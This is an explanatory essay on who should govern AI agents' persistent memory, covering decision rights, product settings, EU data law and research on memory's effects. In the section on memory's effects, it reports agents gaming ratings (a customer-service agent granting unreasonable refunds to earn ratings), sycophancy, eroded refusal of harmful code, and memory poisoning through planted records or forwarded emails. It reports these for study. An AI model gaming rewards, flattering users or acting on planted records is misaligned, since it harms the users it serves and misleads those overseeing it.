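# Who Should Govern the Persistent Memory That Shapes an AI Agent's Behavior

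## What is an AI agent's persistent memory, and what is there to govern?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or editing files. Its persistent memory is the information it keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones. A memory record is a single stored item, such as a fact about the user or a standing permission. The provider is the company that runs the agent, and in most products today it also stores the memory.

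These records need governing because agents act on them. If an agent has a record that its user prefers aisle seats, it books an aisle seat. Anyone who can alter the record can alter the booking, without changing the underlying model and quite possibly without the user noticing. The wrong seat does little harm, but agents act in the same way on records of allergies, spending limits and permission to send money. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, opens with an agent that submits an outdated medical record while renewing a driver's license. The user loses benefits and never learns why.

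### Memory, the conversation and training

Most agents are built around a large language model, which works on the text in its context window. The window has limited length. It holds the current conversation and any files the agent has opened, and it empties when the session ends. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are normally identical for every user. Persistent memory usually consists of files or database entries outside the model. Software copies some of them into the context window at the start of a session, or later when they look relevant. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, its agent for programmers, starts every session with a fresh context window and uses saved files to bring back knowledge from earlier sessions.

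*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from long context, which is a matter of capacity, and from retrieval, where a system looks up passages in a collection of documents. Unlike either, memory requires decisions about what to store, when to update or delete it, and which of two conflicting records takes precedence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that a retrieval system reads a collection other people curate, whereas an agent with memory fills its own store from experience. The agent therefore has to handle untrustworthy entries, outdated facts and erasure requests. An agent has persistent memory if it carries records over and acts on them, even if it wakes only once a day. One that runs around the clock but resets between requests has none.

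Some experimental systems blur the line between memory and training by writing new experience into the model's weights or into small add-on modules. This makes governance much harder, because a fact absorbed into weights has no entry that a user can open, edit or delete, as an external record does. Ding and colleagues found no system that could trace a behavior to the weight update that caused it and undo that update without replaying the whole training history. Han and colleagues likewise rate memory inside the model weakest for auditing and deletion, and external stores strongest. Where a memory is stored therefore determines much of what anyone can later do about it.

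### What the records contain

Memory records come in five main kinds:

- Past events: on March 3 the agent booked a hotel in Lyon, after the bank declined the first card.
- Facts: the user is allergic to peanuts.
- Preferences: the user likes short emails.
- Procedures: the steps that got last month's expense claim through.
- Permissions: the agent may pay invoices under $50 without asking.

Ding and colleagues use the wider term "persistent state", since few people would call a permission a memory. But a permission that outlasts the session shapes the agent's later behavior at least as much as a stored fact does, and raises the same question of who may change it.

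Different kinds of memory fail in different ways. Event logs accumulate and capture private details by accident. Facts become outdated, and an agent can apply a procedure that worked before to a situation it no longer fits. A record can also change from one kind to another. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many sessions until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase, though nobody granted that permission.

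It also matters whether a memory records what the user said or what the system inferred. Frazier and Joseph (2025) observe in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* that agent memories are typically inferences about the user, stored as ordinary sentences. An inferred memory may be wrong, and the user may not know it exists.

### Instructions people write and notes agents write

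In Claude Code, people write standing instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes in a separate folder. Anthropic calls this note-taking feature auto memory and switches it on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. The notes cover the user's role and working preferences, corrections the user has made, the state of ongoing projects, and where to find outside information. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is less, and the agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. The user can read, edit or delete all of these files as plain text. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, which matters for governance because a conclusion can remain after the conversation that would show where it came from has been deleted.

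The model reads both the instructions and the notes as guidance, and may fail to follow them. Saved permissions, by contrast, are rules that Anthropic says the program enforces whatever the model decides. When a user approves certain actions with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program stores a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. A remembered instruction not to publish code and a stored rule that blocks the publishing command are therefore both persistent memory, but only the rule restricts what the program lets the agent do.

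Mixing these categories is risky. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives the example of a coding convention that a project's maintainers approved and an inference an agent made during a task. If both are stored in one file without labels, the inference can end up with the same authority as the approved rule. A web page the agent once read poses the same risk. The page is a source, and a note about it may become a memory, but neither should become an instruction just because it remains stored.

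### The life of one record

Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that notices its user goes to the local pub after days with more than three hours of meetings. It starts reserving a table whenever the calendar fills up, but the user is trying to cut back on drinking. Ding and colleagues divide the life of a memory record into ten stages, and the agent's record of this habit can pass through all of them.

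The agent observes some calendar entries and card payments, and writes a record that the user likes the pub after heavy meeting days. This already turns a handful of visits into a standing taste. The record should then be validated, meaning checked before it takes effect, for example by asking the user. Ding and colleagues call this the missing gate because most systems store and trust a record in one step. The software then organizes the record, perhaps by merging it into a summary that describes the user as a sociable person who goes out on weekdays. On a busy Thursday, the software retrieves the record, and the agent acts on it by booking a table and paying a deposit.

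Correcting the record after the user objects is the harder half of the problem. An update should replace the old record with the new one, but *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) points out that an agent can answer correctly from the current conversation while obsolete information stays active in its store. The agent could then apologize and still make another reservation the following Thursday. If the user deletes the original sentence, the summary built on it may survive. An audit would establish which record led to the bookings. Rollback goes further by returning memory to an earlier state and finding everything the agent derived from the bad record or did because of it, here the summary, the reservations and the deposit. Changing a database cannot reverse a payment, so the agent can only cancel the reservations and ask for the deposit back, which the pub may refuse.

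Research has concentrated on writing and retrieving memory. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, compared with 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback. None reports how well recovery worked after memory was corrupted, or what resources it required. The collection doesn't cover the whole field, but most of the search rounds targeted governance work, which makes the shortage harder to dismiss. The 27 works on rollback include undoing a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world, so fewer than 27 deal with the last of these.

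Ding and colleagues' claim covers records that are both lasting and consequential. They argue that such records are common because agents keep credentials, long-held preferences and lists of open commitments. That seems right to me, since an agent with a payment card and a year of notes already has such records. One could defend the neglect on the grounds that most agent memory is disposable, a wrong preference is easy to overwrite, and many agents serve a single user who trusts them. Ding and colleagues accept this defense for short-lived memory.

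### Six properties of a record

To say what governing a record would involve, Ding and colleagues model it as more than its content:

*s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩

Here *v* is the content (the sentence about the pub) and *τ* is a timestamp. The other six entries are properties that someone has to set, check or keep.

| Property | The question it answers | For the pub record |
| --- | --- | --- |
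| Authority (*a*) | Who or what permits this record to influence an action? | Nobody; the agent inferred it |
| Scope (*c*) | Which users, tasks, tools and periods may it serve? | This user's evening plans, and certainly not an insurance application |
| Mutability (*m*) | Can it change, expire or be locked? | It should lapse when the habit does |
| Provenance (*p*) | What source, date and processing produced it? | Calendar and card entries, condensed by the agent |
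| Recoverability (*r*) | Can someone find and reverse what followed from it? | Only if each booking links back to it |
| Actionability (*k*) | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | Stored as a preference, used as a standing order |

Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. The properties depend on one another. A record that can trigger a payment needs firmer authority and better recoverability than one that only affects the tone of an email. Recoverability depends on provenance, which summaries tend to omit. Authority is the property the literature covers least, appearing in 72 of the 435 works.

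### Decision rights

The six properties leave open who gets to set them. A record may need authority before an agent acts on it, but that doesn't tell us whether the user, the provider or an employer grants the authority. In the Data Governance Institute's *Definitions of Data Governance*, governance is a system of decision rights and accountabilities that lays down "who can take what actions with what information". Before any rule comes a prior choice, according to the Data Governance Institute's *Framework Component #6*: who decides, when, and by what criteria. For agent memory, the decision rights are the powers to:

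- write a record, or let an agent or another person write one;
- read it, or let an agent use it;
- correct it;
- share it with another person, agent or service;
- move it to another provider in a usable form, which is what portability means;
- delete it, along with the copies and summaries made from it;
- inspect it together with its history, to check what happened;
- suspend it, so that the agent stops using it while the record itself survives.

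There is no reason for one party to hold all eight rights, and there are some good reasons against it. Frazier and Joseph note that changing a hometown is trivial, while changing a salary history matters once the agent deals with tax authorities. The rights can also conflict. A log that nobody can alter is excellent for inspection but makes genuine deletion hard. Suspending a memory is useful here because it can stop the harm without destroying the evidence. AAIF adds that when several people share a memory, two of them may both have the right to write to it and disagree about its contents.

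Different parties can also hold legal and practical control. For example, a user may have the legal right to delete a record when only the provider can access the backup. The memory holder is the person or body with both kinds of control over the store, and it does not have to be the company that runs the agent.

### Who has a stake

The user wants a working agent, some privacy, and the ability to leave. The provider has to secure the stored memory and needs records to make its product useful. But it also benefits if memory is hard to move, because customers who would have to start from scratch elsewhere tend to stay. Frazier and Joseph expect companies to argue that the insights their systems draw from a user's data are proprietary.

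Employers have a stake because a workplace agent's memory mixes the firm's confidential material with one worker's habits, and both the firm and the worker have a claim to it when the worker resigns. The memory can also include a colleague or spouse who appears in the user's inbox but has never used the agent or agreed to anything. These people might also be able to write to the memory, as when a colleague adds a note about how the user likes to receive replies.

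The public has the largest stake where agents help run transport or decide on benefits, because errors there can spread from one system to the next, according to New America. Anyone an agent harms by acting on a corrupt record also has a stake. These people usually have no contract with the provider and no login.

### Three tests and three models

Users control an agent's memory if they can find out what it holds, change it, decide who else gets it and take it elsewhere. Formal rights alone are not enough to give them that control. An agent that asked permission for every record would give users full control in theory, but Frazier and Joseph suspect that they would soon approve everything, as many do with cookie notices. Agents also pass data between services, and according to CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI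 and digital technology, the shift to agents dilutes users' control over where their personal data goes.

Accountability requires that, after an agent has acted, someone can establish which records led to the action, who added them and who must answer for it. Ding and colleagues use the term "temporal accountability" for being able to show what the agent knew, when it knew it, why it acted, and how to find and repair records that later prove contaminated. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) requires every write to have an authenticated source and an explicit authorization check, and every record to have a history that leads back to the original write through any later merging or summarizing.

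Safety oversight means detecting, investigating and correcting dangerous agent behavior, whether providers, auditors or public authorities do it. They must be able to reach the relevant records in time, understand them, and stop or fix what the agent is doing. A human supervisor is not enough because, as New America argues, people who can't see how an agent reached its decisions can only watch the mistakes happen.

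The tests conflict with each other. A user who can erase everything at once has strong control but may destroy what an investigator needs. An overseer who can read everyone's memory threatens users' control.

Three models from data-governance law divide the rights differently. Under the property model, the user owns the memory and can exclude others from it. Under the fiduciary model, whoever holds the memory, either the provider or the independent trustee of a data trust, must legally act in the interests of the people it serves. The cooperative model gives the memory to an organization that those people own and run democratically.

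## How does stored memory change what an agent does?

The property, fiduciary and cooperative models all assume that controlling an agent's memory gives some control over its behavior. Researchers can check this by running the same agent with its accumulated memory and again after a reset, then comparing what it does. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework paper, argues that this comparison measures memory better than asking whether the agent can recall a stored fact. The software may never find a stored record, or the language model may receive it and not use it, or use it and still act the same way. For example, an agent may correctly report that its user hates early flights and still book one for 6 a.m.

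### Gains from memory

*SCLATE*, by Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple (2026), provides the broadest evidence that memory helps. It tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, inside Claude Code and a second agent program, Hermes. Each agent worked through 346 rounds of tasks over 30 simulated workdays, and rules from earlier sessions applied again in later ones. The baseline was the same program with its memory switched off.

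Built-in memory raised every model's score, by 6 to 20 percentage points in Claude Code and by 4 to 22 in Hermes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 48.8% to 65.0% in Claude Code. Adding a separate memory system often raised scores further, but in 11 of 50 comparisons the agent did worse than with built-in memory alone. The agent programs ran unmodified, so these results are better evidence about deployed agents than most laboratory work, although the workdays were simulated.

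With memory switched off, the agents could still search transcripts of earlier sessions, though most rarely did. One Gemini model used 7.6% of its tool calls for these searches, compared with at most 1.6% for the others, and it also had the highest score without memory. A user who deletes an agent's notes but keeps the transcripts may therefore leave the agent with access to more of its past than they realize.

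Jung and colleagues also found that training changes what a model saves to memory. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the first 20 simulated days and compared the facts it extracted for a memory system before and after training. The share of facts that named the user as someone involved fell from 65.3% to 31.5%, while the share naming the agent rose from 15.7% to 47.0%. The trained model recorded more of what the agent had done and less of what people had told it. So whoever trains the model influences what is in memory, even if someone else owns the store.

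### When simpler methods do better

Ding and colleagues discuss several studies in which purpose-built memory performs worse than one of two simpler baselines: an agent that keeps its entire history in the context window, or an agent with no history. A memory system that does worse than the full history has discarded or distorted useful information but may still be worth having, while one that does worse than no history harms the agent's performance.

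For the first baseline the main source is Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*. They gave agents sequences of related problems in six domains, among them software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, so what it works out early should save effort later. Asawa and colleagues measured how much of the available improvement came from experience:

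*gain* = (*r*<sub>with history</sub> − *r*<sub>reset</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>reset</sub>)

Here *r* is the average reward and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest average reward obtainable. A gain of 0% means experience made no difference, and 100% means it closed the whole gap between the reset agent's average reward and *r*<sub>max</sub>.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain of any system, 25.4%. With a notepad that it maintained itself, the same model reached 18.2%. GPT-5.4 reached 20.1% with full history and 20.2% with Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the relevant ones, but only 7.8% with a notepad and 8.6% with ACE, which keeps a running playbook of lessons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without one. Each figure averages five runs per task and the margins of error are wide, so these results don't establish that plain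 history generally beats memory systems. All twelve configurations had a positive gain, so even the weaker memory systems beat a reset.

Long-lived agents can't keep using the full-history method indefinitely. The sequences ran to tens of problems, but a year of someone's email and appointments won't fit in a context window. The agent eventually has to summarize its history or select from it, which is when the losses occur.

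Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's written memory. The agent's performance rose at first, then fell below what it would have been with no memory. The damage depended on how much the model had condensed the memory and could not be traced to any single bad record. This is a problem for a right of correction, because a user who inspects such a memory may find no faulty sentence to fix.

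### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic test of whether memory increases it. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

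Five models answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Another language model labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
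| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, the condensed profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, a user could correct every line of the profile and still get flattering advice, because the provider writes the instruction. The GPT 5.1 results show that the effect isn't inevitable. The study's participants were all students, and because the models only gave advice, we can't tell whether an agent would also act more readily on a user's bad idea.

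Memory can also make models less accurate on factual questions. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems with two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *MemSyco-Bench*. They planted a user's mistaken or irrelevant belief in earlier dialogue and later asked a neutral question on the subject. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the questions correctly without memory, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the seven systems. Its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 49.1% to between 26.0% and 36.0%.

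Keeping the entire dialogue in context did almost as much damage, cutting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 61.7%. The problem therefore comes more from how models use a user's past statements than from how these systems store them. Better search won't fix that, since with Qwen3-8B and three of the systems, 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the software had retrieved the right material. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" made its results worse on average. Every test item contained a misleading memory, so these percentages don't estimate how often a deployed agent goes wrong, but they do show that a harmless-looking personal record can change an answer it is irrelevant to.

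### Agents that become less cautious

In experiments on memory, reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that accumulated experience can weaken an agent's refusal to do harmful things. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning changes it in unintended and undesirable ways, which can happen without an attacker.

In the first experiment, a research agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues asked it for harmful code before this experience, with no memory, and again afterwards, with the strategies in its context. Its refusal rate dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the experienced agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

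This is a striking result from a large model, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Shao and colleagues compared the strategies with an empty memory, not with the same amount of unrelated text. Extra text alone can affect behavior. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. Some of the lost caution may therefore come from having a lot of coding material in the context, regardless of the lessons it contains.

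A second experiment used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the seven models tested behaved unsafely. With it, in more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings before but now harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The cases were artificial and designed to tempt the agent into unsafe actions, so the increase from zero is more informative than the 60% figure itself.

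The change can also be sudden. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B remained stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. Its logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn ratings, which likely caused the jump. Shao and colleagues tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds, so we can't estimate from this single run how often such jumps occur. But an agent like this would have passed a safety test at launch, and finding out what went wrong would require a record of its later experience.

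As a simple fix, Shao and colleagues told the model to treat memories as references and make its own decision. In the coding experiment, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and successful harmful requests fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the hand-written cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. These gains are worthwhile for one extra instruction, but the agent was still far less cautious than it was with no memory.

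### Stale and irrelevant records

Some of the harm comes from outdated records. Xiang and colleagues included cases in which the user had changed a preference during the earlier dialogue. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16.3% of the time with the whole dialogue in context, and between 22.0% and 48.6% of the time with the seven memory systems. Asawa and colleagues saw a related problem in their database task, where a migration halfway through makes some of the agent's knowledge obsolete. The agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

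Xiang and colleagues also measured how leaving an outdated record active beside its replacement affects accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53.1% of the time when Mem0 supplied only the updated preference, but 26.4% of the time when Mem0 supplied both the old and updated versions.

Other records are still true but belong to a different part of the user's life than the current question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 such cases, each with a set of memories about one user and a question that some of those memories should not affect. The median model failed on 53% of the cases. On another 200 cases that tested sycophancy, the median failure rate was about 97%.

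Those figures are probably much higher than everyday failure rates, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find cases that provoked failures and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. They also tested only conversation, without tools or actions. The differences between models are more useful. On irrelevant records, failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3-235B. When they swapped the memories among the test cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain the failures.

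Letting fewer records through can reduce their unwanted influence, but it also makes the agent less useful. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict filter that admitted only memories closely resembling the question. It cut irrelevant influence from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it raised the models' failure rate in cases where they needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Using a second language model to pick out the relevant records had a milder effect, reducing irrelevant influence only to 31% and hardly changing sycophancy.

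### PLACE: separate controls on writing and reading

*Memory, Know Your PLACE* tests whether explicit rules can do better than a similarity filter. PLACE is a software layer added to Mem0, with separate controls on what goes into memory and what comes out.

The write-side control starts from a reliable description of what the user has changed, such as a new departure time for a flight. It works out which record should now be active, writes the result to the store, and reads it back to confirm the change took effect. The read-side control gives the model only the stored records that fit the current question. It checks whom each record concerns, when and where it applies, and whether a later record has replaced it.

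The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one 302-turn history spread over four conversations. At 105 points in that history, the researchers compared what the store held with what it should have held. They scored the match from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and wrong facts. Ordinary Mem0 scored 0.488 with the 7B model and 0.414 with the 3B model. The write-side control raised both scores to 1.000. The read-side control left them unchanged because it can't alter the store.

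To measure how much irrelevant records influenced the agent, the researchers built 48 pairs of histories. The two histories in a pair had the same question and relevant records and differed only in irrelevant material, so any difference in the agent's answers showed the influence of that material. With only the write-side control, the answers differed in 12.5% of pairs for the 7B model and 8.3% for the 3B model. Adding the read-side control reduced both rates to zero. For the 7B model, the 95% interval for the reduction is 4.2 to 22.9 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even within this small test.

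The two controls solve different problems, and storing records correctly can create more opportunity for misuse. In a separate set of checks, ineligible records reached the 7B model 29.2% of the time with ordinary Mem0 and 41.7% with the write-side control alone. None reached it with the read-side control, and with both controls the model still got every record it needed. But adding the read-side control to the write-side one lowered the 7B model's score for correct answers from 0.793 to 0.713, while raising the 3B model's from 0.618 to 0.654.

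The perfect scores also depend on help that a deployed agent would not have. The researchers supplied trusted descriptions of what each user statement and question meant, and fixed rules handled the remaining steps. A real agent would have to decide for itself whether "let's do mornings from now on" applies to one project or to every meeting. PLACE doesn't test that labeling, but it shows that rules can keep a memory accurate and confine its influence once someone has labeled the events correctly.

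### Leakage between users and planted records

PersistBench tests whether a user's records turn up in the wrong conversation. Each of its cases has only one user, so it doesn't estimate how often one person's records reach another person's agent. Ding and colleagues warn that this can happen where software fails to enforce a record's scope, especially in memory that several users or agents share, but they don't give a measured rate either.

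The remedies differ too. A database can keep two customers' records apart before any model sees them. Keeping someone's school memories out of a medical answer requires the model to judge what is relevant, and the models in PersistBench are often bad at that. Shared workplace memory needs both remedies, because colleagues may legitimately see some of each other's records.

Outsiders can also plant false records. Ding and colleagues point out that a record written during an ordinary interaction can take effect much later, after the attacker's session has ended, so screening the current request may find nothing suspicious.

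*MemEvoBench* (2026) measures how much contaminated memory and biased user feedback weaken an agent's safety. Attacks succeeded substantially less often when the contaminated memory was removed, but that comparison also ran the three rounds of questions independently, so the missing memory may not explain the whole drop. The vulnerability persisted with A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system than the benchmark's own. The PLACE experiment measured a related problem on a small scale. Conflicting evidence that the researchers inserted contributed to wrong answers in 12.5% of checks with ordinary Mem0 and the 7B model, and in 4.2% with both controls. But PLACE received trustworthy labels for genuine changes, and an attacker would try to make a false record look like a genuine change.

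## Who controls agent memory today?

In most consumer products, the provider holds the agent's memory. It runs the servers, decides which records the agent writes and how long they last, and sets the terms on which users can see or change them. Users can control memory through the settings the provider offers and the data-protection rights they have where they live, but neither makes them the memory's legal owner.

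OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. They began as chatbots but now also carry out tasks, and what they store from conversations can affect those tasks. For example, when Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in the cloud, it shares one memory with Claude's chats.

### What the settings allow

Three documents from the second half of 2026 describe most of the controls: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google's undated help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, explains how to edit what Gemini has saved.

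| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See | A summary that may leave out details; on some plans, a list of saved memories | A list of topics that Anthropic describes as complete | Facts the user asked Gemini to save |
| Correct | Type a correction or edit a saved memory | Edit a topic or ask in a chat | Edit a saved fact |
| Switch off | Yes, but limited safety uses continue | Yes, either keeping the records or erasing them | Yes |
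| Export | Conversations, ratings and lists of shared chats | Conversations and memory entries | Chats, uploads, generated media and custom assistants |
| Delete | Each saved memory, and each place the information came from | One topic or everything | The chat that contained the information |
| What can remain | Logs of deleted memories, for up to 30 days | Memory entries made from deleted chats | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

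Deleting a chat has different effects in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop drawing on it. In Claude, memory entries made from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them too, and the same can happen in ChatGPT. To make ChatGPT forget a back injury, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then remove mentions of it from the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option only reduces future references and leaves the source in place.

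Connected apps complicate deletion in Gemini as well. In March 2026, Google told users who wanted Gemini to forget something from an app such as Gmail to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app. If they did only one, Gemini could find the information again in the remaining chats or the connected app. Deleting the original email might not affect Gemini's answers for days.

Claude's pause setting comes closest to a right to suspend memory, since Claude keeps its records but stops using them. ChatGPT sometimes lets users inspect what shaped an answer by listing the chats, memories or files that contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

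All three companies can keep some data after a deletion. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules deleted chats for erasure within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default. It disconnects the chats its human reviewers see from the user's account, which gives the user some privacy but means that deleting their activity doesn't delete those copies.

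Deleting a record also doesn't remove what a model learned from it in training. OpenAI may train on personal users' chats and remembered information unless they opt out, and Google trains on saved Gemini activity while the Keep Activity setting is on.

At work, the employer has some of the controls. In August 2026, Anthropic told organizations that switching off Claude's memory would immediately delete every member's entries. By November, it had changed this so that the entries are kept and Claude can use them again if the organization turns memory back on. The change preserves evidence, but members can't view or delete their own entries while memory is off, although data exports still include them. Over the same three months, Anthropic also turned memory on by default for members of most new organizations, where previously an owner had to enable it. Users therefore can't be sure that a setting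 they rely on will work the same way next quarter.

### Who writes the records, and what survives deletion

In early 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) tested this claim against 7,051 memory updates and found that users had asked for only 4.64% of them. ChatGPT made the rest on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.1%, in chat histories from 80 people.

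An automatic record may be something the user said, rather than something ChatGPT inferred, and the user may be glad to have it remembered. But the figures show that the provider's software makes nearly all the decisions about what to record, and users can only review them afterwards.

That review depends on users seeing everything the provider stores. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether users do. They invented two people with personal details that an agent would be unlikely to guess, and had these personas chat with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. They then questioned each agent in five ways, first with all memory on, then with only persistent memory on, and then after deleting everything. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

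On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20% less information than the agents had stored. After complete deletion, the agents leaked much less, but all five still revealed some details, including some about health and self-harm. Jarin and colleagues also pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", which a forwarded email might include. Copilot then stored 25% more sensitive details than in ordinary chats, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. Someone who writes an email can therefore accidentally add to the memory of another person's agent.

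Two invented users are too few to estimate how often real people's details survive deletion. The Claude results may also be out of date, because Anthropic had moved users to a new memory system by the end of August. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, so a leak soon after a deletion doesn't necessarily break its terms. But a user who deletes everything and sees an empty page still can't tell whether the agent has kept any of it.

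*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something. Some had repeatedly deleted the information or asked the assistant to forget it, and still doubted that it was "truly gone". The survey admitted only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so we can't use it to estimate how common that is.

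### European rights, and why portability is narrower

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and very similar UK law give people rights that a provider can't remove by changing its settings. Under the right of access, people can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which is how the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* got their ChatGPT histories. They can also have inaccurate data corrected, and they can demand erasure in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on and it has no other legal ground for using the data. The company normally has a month to respond, and it can refuse erasure if, for example, the law requires it to keep the data.

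These rights can cover inferred memories as well as stated facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. An agent's note that its user likes the pub after heavy meeting days fits that description. The note may be harder to correct than a birth date, since the company could reply that it is a fair reading of the user's habits.

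The right of portability is narrower. It entitles people to receive their data in a structured, machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, to have the company send it directly to another provider. But it covers only data the person "has provided", and only if the company processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. In guidelines from 2017, EU regulators interpreted "provided" broadly to include data a company observes while someone uses its service, such as search history, but not what the company derives from that data, such as a credit score.

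The user in the pub example could therefore demand a copy of the agent's conclusion, dispute it and perhaps have it erased. The right to portability would cover the calendar entries the user supplied, but generally not the conclusion. Other memories are harder to classify as provided or inferred. If someone writes "I'm vegetarian" and the system stores "User is vegetarian", the system has reworded a fact the user provided. If the user rewrites an inferred memory, they have arguably provided the new version.

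The right of access may fill part of this gap, since agent memories are usually ordinary sentences. A user can request a copy of an inferred memory and paste it into another assistant, but can't insist on a structured file or a direct transfer.

Companies can offer more than portability requires. Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports. Google's privacy notice lists "personalized insights" among the content Gemini generates, but Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* mentions only chats, uploads, generated media and Gems, which are custom versions of Gemini.

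Whether users have a right to data portability also depends on the legal basis a company chooses for processing their data. The right doesn't apply to data processed on the basis of the company's legitimate interests. Google relies on that basis when it tailors answers using location and past conversations, but relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature.

Consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. In April 2026, Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced that Memory would be on by default in the UK, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported the same default for Europe. Unless Google separately asks people to agree before the feature starts, that default is hard to reconcile with relying on consent.

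### Could cookie rules cover memory on a user's device?

An agent's memory can also be stored on the user's phone or computer, as Claude Code's notes are. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Memory as cookies?*, argue that the EU law behind cookie banners applies to this memory. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device. They discuss an exception for storage or access that is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested.

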